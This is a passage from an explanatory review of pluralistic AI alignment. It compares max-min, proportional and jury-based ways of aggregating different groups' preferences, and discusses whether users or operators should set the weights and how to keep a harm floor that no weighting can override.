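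The usual objection to max-min is that one group can determine the outcome for everyone, even if that group is small or its reward is badly measured. Suppose the religious group's reward model wrongly scores the compromise at 0.1. Max-min then selects the secular and spiritual replies with equal probability, and everyone's true expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The average rule would still select the secular reply.

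Measuring each group against a baseline, as regret does, makes the damage easier to bound. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) proves that errors in the baselines raise the worst group's excess loss by at most the gap between the largest and smallest error. Misjudging every baseline by the same amount therefore doesn't affect the result, but misjudging one group's baseline by much more than the others can raise that loss.

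Mixed objectives weaken the objection to varying degrees. Ramesh and colleagues give the worst-off group a weight of $\chi$ in the objective and the average a weight of $1 - \chi$. If the average weights groups by population, the compromise reply wins in the example once $\chi$ exceeds 0.25. That threshold rises to 0.39 if the religious minority makes up 1% of users, but it never exceeds 0.4, however small the minority. A developer who sets $\chi$ at 0.5 therefore still lets a handful of users determine everyone's reply.

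Another option is to penalize the adversary for moving the weights. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) adds a KL term to stop all the weight from going to one group. If the term measures distance from the population shares, each group's weight is proportional to its share times an exponential of its loss. The same loss gap that raises a 20% group's weight to 40% then raises a 1% group's weight to only 2.6%. This seems the better choice for a developer who distrusts data from tiny groups, but it gives those groups much less protection.

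### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show how to approximate proportional influence without group labels. They define a group as the people who share a favourite reply, and use anonymous comparisons to work out how large each group could be. If 80% of people prefer the secular reply to the spiritual one, at most 20% can have the spiritual reply as their favourite. In general, the upper limit $u_i$ for reply $i$ is the lowest share of votes it gets against any other reply. The policy is then

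$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

If everyone in the example votes for whichever reply they value more, the limits are 0.8 for the secular reply and 0.2 for each of the others. The policy gives the secular reply 67% of the time and each of the others 17%, although the compromise is nobody's favourite. The algorithm can't rule out a different population that would cast the same votes but in which the spiritual reply is nobody's favourite. In that population, 60% rank the replies secular, compromise, spiritual; 20% rank them secular, spiritual, compromise; and 20% rank them compromise, spiritual, secular.

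Both groups in the example still get 83% of their proportional share. The guarantee weakens as the number of replies grows, because no method that relies on pairwise comparisons can ensure every group more than $2/M$ of its share when there are $M$ replies, or a tenth when there are 20. Under the method, a group with population share $w$ can't raise its favourite reply above $(w+1)/2$ by misreporting its preferences, so a fifth of the population can't push its favourite past 60%.

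Proportionality necessarily conflicts with majority rule. When one reply beats every other in head-to-head votes, majority rule always chooses it, but proportionality requires sometimes choosing replies that smaller groups prefer. Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary preference training picked films that beat a random film 78% of the time but gave at least one group nothing. The proportional method gave every group at least 49% of its share, but its picks beat a random film 60% of the time.

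The results for the language model Qwen2.5-3B were more mixed. When the possible answers were ten colours, the worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with nothing under DPO. On general prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups that differed in expertise, the worst-served group got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. GPT-4.1 also sorted the model's replies by group, which added noise.

### Comparing each group with its own best

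If the model can tell users apart, it can give secular and religious users their own favourites, and the three rules agree. Brodkey and colleagues bound the distortion of such label-aware policies, which compares each group only with its own best fixed mix of replies. With utilities between 0 and 1 and enough data, every group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the reply they value more. The bound is 1.08 when $b$ is 1 and 2.07 when $b$ is 4. It worsens because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. It is much tighter for a group whose members mostly agree on a favourite. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

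In the coffee experiment, learning one policy for everybody raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than serving the four coffees at random. Worst-group distortion, where lower is better, was 1.28 for the learned policy and 1.12 for random serving. In a second test, a language model simulated people rating six explanations of why the sky is blue. Random serving did much worse there, at 1.74 against 1.36 for the learned policy, partly because two of the explanations were wrong.

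### Who decides?

Wu and Bodhwani observe that max-min welfare, population weighting, user choice and public deliberation reflect different normative priorities, so predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to choose among them. In high-stakes settings, they think the choice may need participatory or institutional justification.

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, separates criteria that people may trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. It makes the familiar argument that retraining for every set of preferences is infeasible. It concludes that training should produce reusable representations of the criteria and safety limits, which the system can combine differently at deployment as preferences change.

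*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) supports part of this with theorems. Building one set of weights into a model works well when the objective at deployment is stable and matches the training reward. When the objective is uncertain, it loses welfare compared with an idealised system that picks the best response after seeing the objective. Real steering methods also fall short of that ideal.

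One training run can cover many weightings, which weakens the argument that retraining is difficult. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt as percentages and train a single model against an adversary that keeps shifting the training weights towards those on which the model does worst. Training took about nine GPU-hours, a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each weighting, and gave the best Pareto front on most tasks. Users still choose their own weights, and this max-min rule protects users whose choices are unusual.

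*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes putting decisions to a jury of learned models, each representing one participant. The system first learns a small set of shared reward functions, then describes each participant by the weight that person gives each function. At deployment, the language model writes several candidate replies, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, the operator collects a few comparisons from new participants and fits only their weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. If the operator keeps jurors for five periods, their outdated values add at most twice one period's drift to the error in representing the current population.

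Freedman tested the idea on simulated people with hand-specified values meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, they agreed on one question out of three. On the other two, marriage and gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and a rule based on pairwise majorities most often chose the 20th-century jury's. The 16th-century jurors ranked replies much more alike, so they probably voted as a block. Whoever picks the voting rule for a divided jury may therefore decide the outcome.

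Voting on rankings avoids comparing reward scales, but it ignores how strongly people feel. In Shirali and colleagues' example, a representative jury would vote nine to one for a reply that a tenth of users find offensive.

### User choice or operator choice?

People need a common rule only when they have to share an outcome. An online forum, for example, needs one moderation policy. Other users have little stake in what a chatbot tells someone who is grieving, so the user seems the right person to set the weights for private answers like this. When one output affects many people, the operator has to apply some rule and should say what it is.

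An operator is also easier to hold to account than thousands of users with their own settings. Freedman's design helps because an auditor can inspect how each juror model voted. Checking outputs alone may not reveal whose values a system applies. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models had similar output accuracy but differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of making decisions.

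Group-based methods raise privacy problems that self-chosen weights can partly avoid. The traits used to define groups in the coffee experiment included age, gender and having children, and Brodkey and colleagues point to custom instructions and stored memory as sources of information about users. People may have given a chatbot those details for other reasons.

Inferring a user's group is riskier than asking. Suppose a system guesses whether the grieving user is religious and is right 80% of the time for both groups. Because only a fifth of users are religious, half of those it labels religious are secular. The spiritual reply is worth 0.5 on average to the people labeled religious, less than the compromise at 0.6. The secular reply is still a good choice for users labeled secular, because 94% of them are secular. An operator who has to guess should use the compromise when the guess is uncertain.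 Even a correct label can lead to a poor reply, because members of a group disagree and adapting a model to a group can change how sycophantic it is.

User control is hardest to defend when someone asks for harmful settings. In one of Lee and colleagues' example prompts, the user requests 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, then asks how to make a bomb. The same format would let a user set harmlessness to 0%. Even if harmlessness has a positive weight, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh any harm in a weighted sum, so a limit has to apply whatever the weights are.

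*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) puts such a floor before all other aims and accepts that it excludes many preferences people hold. Someone still has to decide what the floor includes. Few people would object to excluding bomb instructions, but a rule against mentioning alcohol, which suited one publisher in Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues' study, would be unreasonable to impose on everyone. This is a reason to keep the universal floor minimal and leave other restrictions to operators. Wu and Bodhwani also want researchers to report who sets such limits and whether they suppress some populations more than others.
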